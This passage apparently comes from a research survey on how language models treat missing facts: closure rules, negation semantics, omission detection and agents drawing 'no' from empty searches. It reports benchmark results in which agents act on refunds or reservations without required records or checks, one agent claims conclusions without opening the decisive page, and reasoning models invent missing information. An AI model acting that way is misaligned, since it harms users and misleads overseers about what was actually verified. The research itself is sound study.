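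Almost all of the models' answers were correct when the rule changed from open to closed in the second turn of ClosureShift. The third turn was harder, when the list of complete facts became shorter but still covered the question. Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these cases. It got exactly half of the conversations right, the score a model would get by always answering "unknown" after the list shrank. It seems to have responded to the change itself, regardless of what remained on the list.

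ClosureBench has three main limits. A script generated its text from templates, so the results don't show whether models would follow the same rules in more varied language. In the agent tasks, the model only makes a decision and cannot search or act. The prompt also specifies exactly which kinds of fact are complete, which retrieved documents rarely do. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model can work out a document's coverage, though a model that fails will probably struggle with real documents too.

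The six models also come from only three developers, DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. The results are not direct evidence about models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which did very well on a different test of stated rules.

### Four readings of "not"

The rules in ClosureBench don't have "not" in their conditions, so they can't form the loops on which Prolog, the well-founded semantics and the stable-model semantics disagree. Bao and colleagues designed NAF-Bench around those loops. Each problem is a logic program in English, with sentences such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", followed by a question about one proposition. The model has to answer under a stated reading of "not": Prolog's, the well-founded semantics, or the credulous or skeptical version of the stable-model semantics. Solvers compute the correct answer for each reading.

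The main test has 120 programs in four groups of 30, and the table lists the groups in order. Programs in the first group have no loop. The second group resembles the question of whether the benefits claimant gets the housing supplement, the third whether that claimant is exempt from the fee, and the fourth whether firm B may bid.

| Type of program | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Prolog |
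| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No loop | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" |
| Even loop, one outcome supports the conclusion | "yes" | "no" | Undefined | Never finishes |
| Even loop, both outcomes support the conclusion | "yes" | "yes" | Undefined | Never finishes |
| Odd loop | "no" | "yes", vacuously | Undefined | Never finishes |

Bao and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI and Anthropic and three open-weight models. The models could answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or "cannot be determined". The last answer is correct wherever the table entry is "undefined" or "never finishes".

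| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Prolog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama3-8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes once the prompt said which reading to use. They gave different answers about the same program when the readings required it, which is what paired accuracy measures.

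Most of o4-mini's errors came from treating undefined propositions as false. In one case it correctly found that a loop left three propositions undefined, but then treated a proposition that depended on the loop as false, carried this through the remaining rules and answered "definitely no". Under the well-founded semantics, the undefined value should have passed to that proposition and along the rest of the chain.

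Two of the open models did much worse when the programs contained loops. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 78% without loops to between 30% and 51% with them, and DeepSeek-R1 32B's fell from 81% to between 35% and 52%. The programs were of similar size, so length was not the cause. In a separate test that varied program size, the open models' accuracy did not steadily decline as the programs grew.

Under the well-founded semantics, Llama3-8B gave a definite answer to 74% of the questions whose answer was "undefined", and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 71%. DeepSeek-R1's score partly reflects how it reported its answers. About 80% of its written reasoning on these questions concluded "undefined", but only 26% ended with the matching option. In some cases the model later reversed its conclusion, and in others the scoring software misread an answer given in prose.

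### Right answers for the wrong reason

An odd loop has no stable model, so a skeptical system answers "yes" to every question about it. A language model can reach the same "yes" without detecting the loop, by following the chain of rules as if "not" caused no problem. Bao and colleagues therefore checked whether each language model's reasoning mentioned that no stable model existed.

| Model | Correct skeptical answers, out of 30 | With the right reason stated | Correct credulous answers, out of 30 |
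| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Llama3-8B | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 14 | 10 | 18 |

Llama3-8B got 25 of the 30 skeptical questions right but only two of the credulous questions about the same programs, where the correct answer is "no". Its score would have looked respectable if Bao and colleagues had tested only the skeptical reading. They found the stated reasons by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed some worded differently, but the drop from 25 to two doesn't depend on that search.

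The order of the rules also affected the open models' answers. Bao and colleagues presented the programs with their rules in four orders, none of which changes the correct answer. At least one of the four answers differed in 54% of cases for Qwen2.5-coder, 64% for Llama3-8B and 67% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates were 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the vocabulary, for example from sensor alarms to audits, changed the open models' answers in 23% to 41% of cases.

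A model can easily receive the same retrieved passages in a different order. If the order changes its answer, even a correct answer is weak evidence that the model is following the stated rule.

### How far the scores generalise

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got their perfect scores on artificial programs of one size. A model that fails about 2.5% of similar programs could still get all 120 right. Bao and colleagues did not test either model on longer programs or on several interacting loops, and real regulations may contain both.

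The open models' low scores also may not represent newer models, because the three tested are fairly old. The public leaderboard for NAF-Bench, which uses a different set of 77 programs, includes the newer Gemma4-31B. Gemma4-31B scored 100% on Prolog's reading and 98.7% on the well-founded semantics, compared with 85.7% and 64.9% for DeepSeek-R1 32B. Gemma4-31B scored lower on the credulous and skeptical readings, at 85.7% and 77.9%. Some of the leaderboard's programs require a search through many possible stable models, so a wrong answer on those may come from a failed search rather than a misunderstanding of "not".

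### When the prompt names no reading

Bao and colleagues also asked about the 120 main programs without specifying a reading. Their only instruction to the models was to use common sense. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on every question. They answered "yes" when the program had no loop or when both outcomes of an even loop supported the conclusion, and "cannot be determined" for all the other programs.

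Their answers fit a simple policy of considering every consistent way to resolve the loop and giving a definite answer only if at least one exists and all of them give the same answer. In the benefits office case, this policy implies that the claimant is exempt from the fee but leaves open whether they get the supplement. It also leaves open whether firm B may bid.

This policy resembles the certain answers of database theory, but uses stable models instead of completions. It differs from all four readings in the test, and is probably more useful than any of them to someone asking about their own entitlements. It grants the fee exemption, which the well-founded semantics leaves undefined, and it avoids the skeptical system's misleading "no" about the supplement. But a developer whose software uses the well-founded semantics would need to say so in the prompt, or the model would answer "yes"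 to some questions that the software leaves undefined.

The other models were less consistent. When the prompt did not name a reading, o4-mini answered "cannot be determined" for 18 of the 30 programs that had no loop, although all four readings give "yes". An open-world reader would also give this answer if the conclusion depended on treating an unproved fact as false. The open models' answers varied even among programs of the same type and matched no single reading.

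## When a document is silent, do models answer "no" or "unknown"?

Few documents state a closure rule, so a model reading a conference index, a drug label or a page of search results has to infer from the document what a missing fact means. It must first notice that the fact is missing, then judge whether its absence justifies a "no". Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately, and models have trouble with both.

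### Noticing that something is missing

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested only the first step. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines. For the poems, the prompt presented this as checking a student's recitation. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others.

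A short computer program could get full marks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 on average, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3, and the weakest model, Mixtral, scored 14.7. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

Models found extra lines much more easily than missing ones. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems, and the three models they tried this on scored about 99.5. The same three models scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding lines missing from poems.

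They then marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of ten underscores. The model still had to work out which line belonged there.

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked with underscores | Gaps marked "missing line" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, which language models use to draw on earlier text. For each word, the model compares a "query" with a "key" at every earlier position and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. A deleted line has no position and therefore no key, whereas a placeholder has both. This explanation fits the results, but a placeholder might also help the model in the same way it would help any reader, by showing how many lines are missing and where.

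The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Llama 4 Maverick's result is still informative because it scored only 40.2 here after applying the stated rules in ClosureBench almost perfectly. A model can therefore apply rules for missing facts correctly and still be bad at detecting when a fact is missing.

### Omissions in clinical notes

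In the poetry test, the model could compare against the original text line by line. A harder version of the task comes up in medicine, where some clinics use software that drafts a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. Developers often check these drafts with a "judge", a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes to test such judges. The notes in each pair differ by one planted error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one.

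Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Their first measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below its correct counterpart, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%. The eight versions reached 79% to 94% when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Two of the versions showed the same gap with a model from another developer.

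A clinic has only one note for each consultation, so the more practical measure is how often the judge flags notes with omissions compared with how often it flags correct notes.

| Method | Flags a note with an omission | Flags a correct note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of the eight judges on the first measure | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes/no judge asked about completeness, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
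| List the facts, then check each one, in several calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List the facts, then check each one, in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed ones. The model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then looks for each one in the note. These methods flagged far more flawed notes than correct ones, but still missed most omissions. Fox and colleagues chose the cut-offs for both methods after seeing the results, but the version with several model calls did almost as well on held-back consultations, where it flagged 20.6% of flawed notes and 2.1% of correct ones. Neither method worked when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

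Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is only rough.

A question about "calibrated retrieval" names the phrase to look for, so a model that reads the whole list can probably notice easily that no title contains it. Judging the list's coverage is more open-ended, because the model must consider what the list leaves out, such as the workshop papers, and the list itself may contain nothing to suggest that they are missing.

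### Answering anyway

A model may also supply an answer that its documents do not contain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in retrieval systems. It calls a context sufficient if it holds all the information needed for a definitive answer. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions from three standard datasets by whether their context was sufficient. The model had matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

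When the context was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially if the answer required combining several facts. Retrieval also made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and on 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the passages often did contain the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that even unhelpful context makes a model more confident.

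The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from training, and others were lucky guesses. One question was whether there was a total eclipse in the United States that year, and a guess would be right half the time. A correct "no" is therefore weak evidence that a model has assessed its source properly.

*AbstentionBench* includes maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted, which removes the figures needed to answer. It compares two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average and often made up the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally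 distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

Inventing an answer is a different mistake from over-closure. Suppose a user has the top 20 search results, none of which mentions "calibrated retrieval", and asks who wrote the paper with that phrase in its title. If the model names an author, it has invented a fact, which none of the three closure rules permits because each treats a missing fact as either false or unknown. If the model replies that there is no such paper, it has inferred a negation, which is over-closure here but would be correct if the list were the full conference index.

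The remedies differ too. Teaching a model to abstain whenever its documents lack a supporting statement would stop it from inventing authors, but would also stop it from giving a justified "no". Whether context is "sufficient" also depends on coverage, since only the full index is sufficient for a "no". Neither *Sufficient Context* nor *AbstentionBench* varies a source's coverage while keeping the question and the facts the same, so neither can measure over-closure on its own.

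### The same facts from two sources

Min and colleagues designed their benchmark, CROWN-QA, to make that comparison. Its main part is 2,500 matched pairs of artificial examples about student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules, and proceedings or catalogues. The two examples in a pair ask the same question and list the same facts, none of which supports a "yes", and differ only in how they describe the source.

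In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The answer is "no" when the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings and "unknown" when they come from the "highlights digest".

In half of the pairs, the second source is partial, like the digest. The other half are scope mismatches, in which the second source is complete but covers the wrong scope, like an index of only the main track.

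The text conveys coverage in one of four ways:

- **Explicit:** it says outright that the list is complete or partial.
- **Paraphrased:** it uses an equivalent phrase, such as "the official registry of all" items of some kind.
- **Implied:** only the type of source gives a clue, as with the master index and the highlights digest.
- **Misleading:** it prominently mentions a complete source, but this does not establish that the facts shown are complete.

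The basic prompt gives no closure rule. The model must decide whether the "observed absence licenses a negative answer" and choose between two labels, "certified negative" and "unknown". Since the prompt already identifies the fact as missing, the model doesn't have to detect the absence. It also has no opportunity to invent an answer, so it only has to make the judgment about coverage.

### Results with no rule stated

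Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. The next table shows their results with the basic prompt. Over-closure is the share of "unknown" items that the model answered "no", and under-closure is the share of "no" items that it answered "unknown".

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Paired accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
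| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

All three models gave more unjustified "no" answers than unjustified "unknown" answers. Each got both versions right in fewer than half of the pairs. Gemma's paired accuracy was slightly below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each item. Gemma answered "no" to nearly everything, so it almost never missed a justified "no".

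Models had more trouble with partial sources than with scope mismatches. The columns headed "'No' to both" show how often a model treated the two sources in a pair as equally complete.

| Model | Partial source: paired accuracy | Partial source: "no" to both | Scope mismatch: paired accuracy | Scope mismatch: "no" to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.0% | 56.6% | 57.6% | 14.6% |
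| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.1% | 67.9% | 69.0% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.1% | 97.9% | 44.2% | 53.9% |

This is surprising, because the mismatches seem harder to notice. One reason may be that a mismatch shows up in the wording, such as "all tracks" in the question and "main track" in the source, or the reverse. A partial source can match the question in everything except whether its list is complete, so a model that compares only topics will miss the gap.

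### When the type of source is the only clue

Paired accuracy also depended on the wording of the partial sources. The next table shows it for pairs with a partial source, again with the basic prompt.

| Model | Explicit | Paraphrased | Implied | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.4% | 36.7% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

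When coverage was only implied, nearly all the errors were on partial sources. Across the four main prompts that Min and colleagues compared, the models were right about 82.4% to 100% of the implicitly complete sources, but only 0% to 27.9% of the implicitly partial ones. The problem extended beyond the highlights digest to partial sources such as an "activity feed", an "update bulletin" and a "briefing summary", and no model was right about any of these types more than 31.6% of the time.

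The low scores on explicit pairs, where the text stated whether the list was complete, may instead come from the basic prompt, which never defines "certified negative". A model could take it to mean that the phrase is definitely not in the list, which is true in both versions. When the prompt explained the rule, Haiku's paired accuracy rose from 38.0% to 97.8% on explicit pairs, but only from 9.3% to 10.6% on implied ones. Confusion about the label can therefore explain much of Haiku's over-closure on explicit pairs, but not its failure to infer that a digest leaves things out.

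It is unclear how well people would do on the implied pairs. The correct labels come from how Min and colleagues constructed the examples, with a manual check of a sample, not from readers' answers. A hurried reader might assume that a "briefing summary" listing three titles was complete. But a reader who was unsure would still get the item right, because the correct answer for an unclear source is "unknown".

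### Real proceedings and drug labels

The second part of CROWN-QA uses real conference proceedings from the ACL Anthology (an online archive of research on language processing) and real drug labels from DailyMed (a US government website). It has 533 sets of three examples. Each set pairs one question with three different extracts, none of which contains the phrase in question.

| Extract | Proceedings | Drug labels | Correct answer |
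| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | All titles from two collections | The whole section on warnings and precautions | "no" |
| Narrower | All titles from one of the two | One numbered subsection | "unknown" |
| Incomplete | Some titles from both | The "Highlights" at the start of the label | "unknown" |

One question is whether the warnings section of the atropine label contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The full section doesn't contain it, so "no" is justified. That answer doesn't establish that atropine is safe for people with kidney disease, since the label might describe the risk in other words or in another section.

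The next table shows how often each model was right with the basic prompt.

| Documents | Model | Full extract | Narrower extract | Incomplete extract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceedings | Qwen3.5-9B | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Proceedings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Proceedings | Gemma-4-12B | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Drug labels | Qwen3.5-9B | 24.7% | 100% | 100% |
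| Drug labels | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 18.7% |
| Drug labels | Gemma-4-12B | 99.3% | 10.5% | 99.3% |

Qwen's main error shifted from over-closure to under-closure. Across both kinds of document, its over-closure rate works out at about 8%, down from 37% on the artificial examples, and its under-closure rate at about 70%, up from 22%. Even when given the entire warnings section of a drug label, it answered "unknown" to three questions in four. Both of Haiku's error rates rose, to about 64% over-closure and 25% under-closure. Gemma's hardly changed, at about 72% over-closure and 2% under-closure.

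The Highlights include a statement that they do not contain all the information needed to use the drug. Haiku still answered "no" to 81% of questions when it saw only the Highlights. Gemma got almost all of these questions right, but it answered "no" to about 90% of questions when it saw a single subsection. The models evidently rely on different cues, and an average score would not show this.

One result from the artificial pairs did carry over to the proceedings, where an incomplete selection of titles was never easier for a model than a complete list from one collection. Min and colleagues compared the two for each of the three models under five prompts, and the incomplete selection was clearly harder in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

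### Where the errors begin

A wrong answer could come from misreading the question, misjudging the source or comparing the two badly. To separate these causes, Min and colleagues used another prompt on the artificial pairs. It asked each model to fill in three fields:

1. what the question covers
2. what the evidence covers, and whether that coverage is complete
3. whether the evidence is complete for the question

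The third field determined the model's answer. For every wrong answer, a program checked the fields in order and recorded the first one with a mistake.

| Model | Wrong answers | First mistake: the question's scope | First mistake: the evidence's coverage | First mistake: the final judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 858 | 24.4% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 606 | 23.9% | 45.4% | 30.7% |
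| Gemma-4-12B | 1,438 | 26.7% | 72.0% | 1.3% |

The errors most often began with the description of the evidence. The method may understate how often this happened, because an answer with mistakes in both of the first two fields counts only towards the first. Gemma almost never described both scopes correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. When it described the digest as a complete record, its "no" followed logically from that mistake. Haiku's conclusions were less consistent with its descriptions, since both descriptions passed the check in nearly a third of its wrong answers.

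The program applied fixed rules to free text, so it may have marked some acceptable descriptions as wrong. The fields also record only what a model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer. Still, the results suggest that the models failed more often at recognising what sort of list they were given than at comparing one scope with another, as the containment condition requires.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

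On CROWN-QA's artificial pairs, the models mostly answered "no" without justification. On ClosureBench, where the prompt states a formal local rule, Belardinelli and colleagues found that the models' typical mistake was to answer "unknown" without justification.

Neither pattern is universal. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes in ClosureBench, and DeepSeek V4 Flash switched to over-closure when its evidence came from two sources. Qwen switched the other way when CROWN-QA moved from artificial examples to real documents. A model's tendency to say "no" or "unknown" can therefore change with the evidence it is given, so a single test isn't enough to label a model cautious or rash.

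No experiment has established why the two benchmarks differ, so the following explanations are interpretations. The simplest is that no model was tested on both. The three models in CROWN-QA also differ greatly from one another, so a different selection might have changed the overall result.

The wording probably matters as well. In ClosureBench, a model that overlooks the relevant entry in the list of which kinds of fact are complete will default to "unknown". CROWN-QA describes its sources in ordinary English. People often take ordinary answers to be exhaustive, so a model that has learned from human conversation may read a sentence saying that a digest "lists these paper titles" as meaning "and no others".

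The answer options could push models in the same directions. In ClosureBench, "false" is a claim about the service or the patient in the record, so a model may be less likely to choose it when no line of the record denies the statement. CROWN-QA tells the model that the fact is absent and then offers "certified negative", which a model can choose just to confirm that the fact is absent. Giving the same models the same scenarios in both formats would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

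CROWN-QA tested no frontier models. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest line of models. Bao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed every reading of "not" that a prompt specified. Neither benchmark tested whether such models would recognise, without being told, that a highlights digest leaves papers out.

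## What do models conclude when their own search finds nothing?

A model given a conference index only has to judge what the index covers. An agent, a model that can run searches and use other tools, also decides where to look and when to stop. It may consult the wrong sources or stop too soon, so a "no" answer can be unjustified even if every source it consulted was complete.

### Four kinds of empty result

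Suppose a company's payment system fails for an hour. A week later, a manager asks an agent, "Was a postmortem written for this incident?" The company keeps its postmortems, which are reports on what went wrong, in an online document library. The agent doesn't find one. This could have happened in four ways.

| Result | What happened | What the agent can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty match | The search of the library worked and matched nothing | "No", if the library holds every postmortem and the search would have found it |
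| Failed lookup | The library did not respond | Nothing about the postmortem |
| Stale data | The agent searched a copy of the library from the day after the incident | At most that no postmortem existed on that day |
| Place never searched | The agent looked through support tickets and never opened the library | Nothing about the library |

All four can end in the same reply, "I found no postmortem", so the manager can't tell them apart without seeing what the agent did.

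Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that software label every lookup as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If the agent needs a piece of evidence and the lookup didn't resolve it, the agent should withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person. Either way, it should name what is missing. The software should never replace a failed lookup with a default value. For example, it shouldn't report that a facility has zero capacity because its database timed out. Song also wants the company to decide in advance whether an empty match counts as "no".

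When an agent never searches a place, the omission is harder to catch because there is no lookup to label. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which sorts the failures of search agents by cause, calls this a "Search Coverage Gap". One of its examples is an agent that leaves out an official source.

Even if the library is complete and current, a search that finds nothing may not answer the manager's real question. If engineers have two weeks to write a postmortem, its absence after one week doesn't mean they neglected it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a program that checks whether someone failed to meet an obligation. The program accepts a "no" only if a deadline exists and it has reviewed every page of the record. Even then, someone may have met the obligation in a way the record doesn't capture, for example by emailing the postmortem straight to a director.

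### Did the agent check the right places?

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, turned the postmortem question into a test. GroundEval scores agents on what they searched as well as what they answered, and its "Silence" questions ask whether something happened. The setting is a simulated company with nine systems, including email, support tickets and a document library. GroundEval works out which places an agent must check as follows:

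1. The test's author pairs a type of event with the response that should follow it, such as an incident and its postmortem, and lists where that response would appear.
2. A program scans the company's event log for incidents that have no matching postmortem within the allowed time.
3. For each one, the program records the absence, together with the places that an agent must check before answering "no".

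Other questions concern responses that do exist, so an agent can't do well by always answering "no". The score is

0.3 × answer + 0.7 × search path

Flynt gives the search most of the weight because justifying a "no" is harder than producing one. An agent that correctly guesses "no" without checking anything therefore scores at most 0.3.

In one case, the question was whether a library page involving an employee called Jamie dated from 2 March 2026. There were eleven documents to check, including the page itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered that Jamie had created no page that day and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant one. It cited a meeting and a different page as evidence but had never opened Jamie's page. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.191 overall.

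Flynt then showed the question and the agent's written answer to two other models, which rated the answer 0.9 and 0.85. One praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the document library). The ratings show how convincing an account of an inadequate search can be. They are not a fair test of whether language models can audit a search, because neither model had the log of the agent's searches or the correct answer.

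In another case, the agent had to decide whether an incident had led someone to write a summary of contacts with an outside company. It opened a support ticket that listed a related chat thread, but it didn't open the thread, which connected the incident to the summary. It searched for "contact summary", found nothing and concluded that there was no connection.

These cases show how a false "no" can arise, but not how often it does. There were only 39 Silence questions, and Flynt tested one model. The model scored 0.359 with the search tools and 0.487 without them. That gap is about five questions and could easily be chance.

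Using a list of places to check also assumes that the list covers every relevant place. When GroundEval drafts its requirements from an agent's run, the draft includes only the places that agent visited, and a human reviewer has to add the rest. If the reviewer forgets a shared drive where some teams file postmortems, an agent can get full marks without searching it.

### Stopping too soon

An agent can also look in the right place but read too little of it. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three agents on finding every document that met a condition, such as medical papers reporting a kidney injury as a drug reaction. The ten collections each held about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, and roughly 5% qualified.

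The agents recognised relevant documents well when they had only 100 documents to sort, with average F1 scores of 93 to 94. When they had to search a large collection, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4. It found 82% of the relevant documents, while the agent using GPT-6.1 Sol found 63% and the one using GPT-6 Astra found 70%. The GPT agents mostly searched for patterns in the text, and the share of relevant documents they found fell sharply as the collections grew.

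The GPT agents rarely said that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of a collection. Except for the smallest sets, every collection contained hundreds of relevant documents or more, so this doesn't show what the agents would report after finding none. But an agent that misses a third of the relevant documents without warning the user could also miss the only relevant document in a collection.

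Sometimes the search tool stops before it has returned everything relevant. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched, and varied how much the search revealed about the second one. The table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking which reservation the user meant. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

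| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

Without a warning, even a perfect agent could not have known that the list was partial, because the tool's description was the same as for a complete list. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's searches return the same results whether there are one or two matches, it will act before asking the user equally often in both cases. The argument resembles Li and Song's comparison of two worlds with the same evidence.

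The note is a better test of how agents treat a missing record. It didn't change the earlier agents' behaviour, although most could report, when asked separately, that other matches might exist. The newest models usually stopped, but they went ahead more often when the warning appeared only in the tool's description, in 38% to 81% of runs.

### Acting without the evidence

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a search can't produce a record they need. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, gives agents jobs such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent should first confirm that the charge is a duplicate and that the customer qualifies for a refund.

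One experiment took 43 cases in which the agent should act and made one decisive record unavailable in each. Across three configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs its tools, removing the record reduced how often the agents acted by 37 to 45 percentage points. They still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the episodes they completed.

Lin and colleagues then kept the record unavailable and changed what the agent was told about it. The table shows how many of the 43 cases ended in an action.

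| Condition, with the record still missing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further change | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Relevant tool responses presented to the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester states that the record was checked and is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The warning had no clear effect. The requester's assurance discouraged the agent in all three configurations, although one might expect it to do the opposite. The assurance may have drawn attention to the missing record, which the general warning did not mention.

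An agent may have acted because it found no obstacle to the refund and concluded that there was none, which is closed-world reasoning. McCarthy's school bus reasons this way under the rule "cross if not train". The agent may also have thought the other records were enough, or followed the instruction without considering the missing record at all. In 65 of the 66 episodes where an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record, but it may not have asked for that exact record, or noticed that it was missing, before acting. Acting without evidence is a failure in any of these cases, but it doesn't prove that the model inferred a negation, and stopping doesn't prove that the model recognised the gap.

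Agents also acted too early when every record was available. In the benchmark's single-action tasks, agents acted before completing the required checks in 37% to 67% of the episodes where they took an action. ClosureBench's action tests supplied all the facts in the prompt, and models there more often asked for information they didn't need. An agent that has to collect its own facts can also fail to look for them.

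### When searching is worse than not searching

A fruitless search can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this with six models and difficult research questions. Each model first answered from memory. It then answered with a search tool, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the correct answer. The models had four attempts at each question and got credit if any attempt was right.

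The models answered 26.1% of the questions on average from memory, but 6.2% with the search tool. Every model did worse with the tool, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the fall to agents using search mainly to confirm their own guesses. More than half of their queries contained ideas that first appeared in the model's reasoning, not in a document. After a failed search, they often just reworded the query. The paper argues that a robust agent would discount the results of failed searches and keep its plausible answer.

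There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the search index still contained misleading documents that looked relevant but did not support the correct answer, and the models may have followed these instead of reacting to the missing evidence. Second, the models were told to make their "best educated guess" when answering from memory, but to avoid unsupported speculation when searching. Some of the lost answers may therefore have been guesses that the models no longer offered.

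Whether the models should have kept their answers is also debatable. They didn't know that anyone had removed the evidence, and finding nothing in a good index is a reason to doubt a remembered answer, though it doesn't refute it. The scores don't show how often the models dropped an answer for this reason, because declining to answer and giving the wrong name both counted as failures.

### "No such study exists"

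The same problem arises with deep-research systems, which search the web and write reports. If a system can't find a study that a user asks for, it can accurately say that it found none, but saying that none exists is a claim about everything ever published, which a web search almost never covers.

*PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to invented concepts, reports that web search often helped commercial chatbots abstain, probably because the search returned no matches. This was an informal observation, not a measured result. An empty search also doesn't prove that a concept is invented. The benchmark treated concepts as invented if they didn't appear in a large collection of web text, but a later web search flagged 4.6% of them as real. Removing those concepts did not change the findings.

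In *From Intent to Evidence*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on requests with false premises. One request was for the core arguments of a nonexistent Goldman Sachs report on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation. Another was for the same figure from five fund companies' reports, though some of the reports omitted it. A third type of request was for a comparison of two annual reports on a topic that at most one of them discussed.

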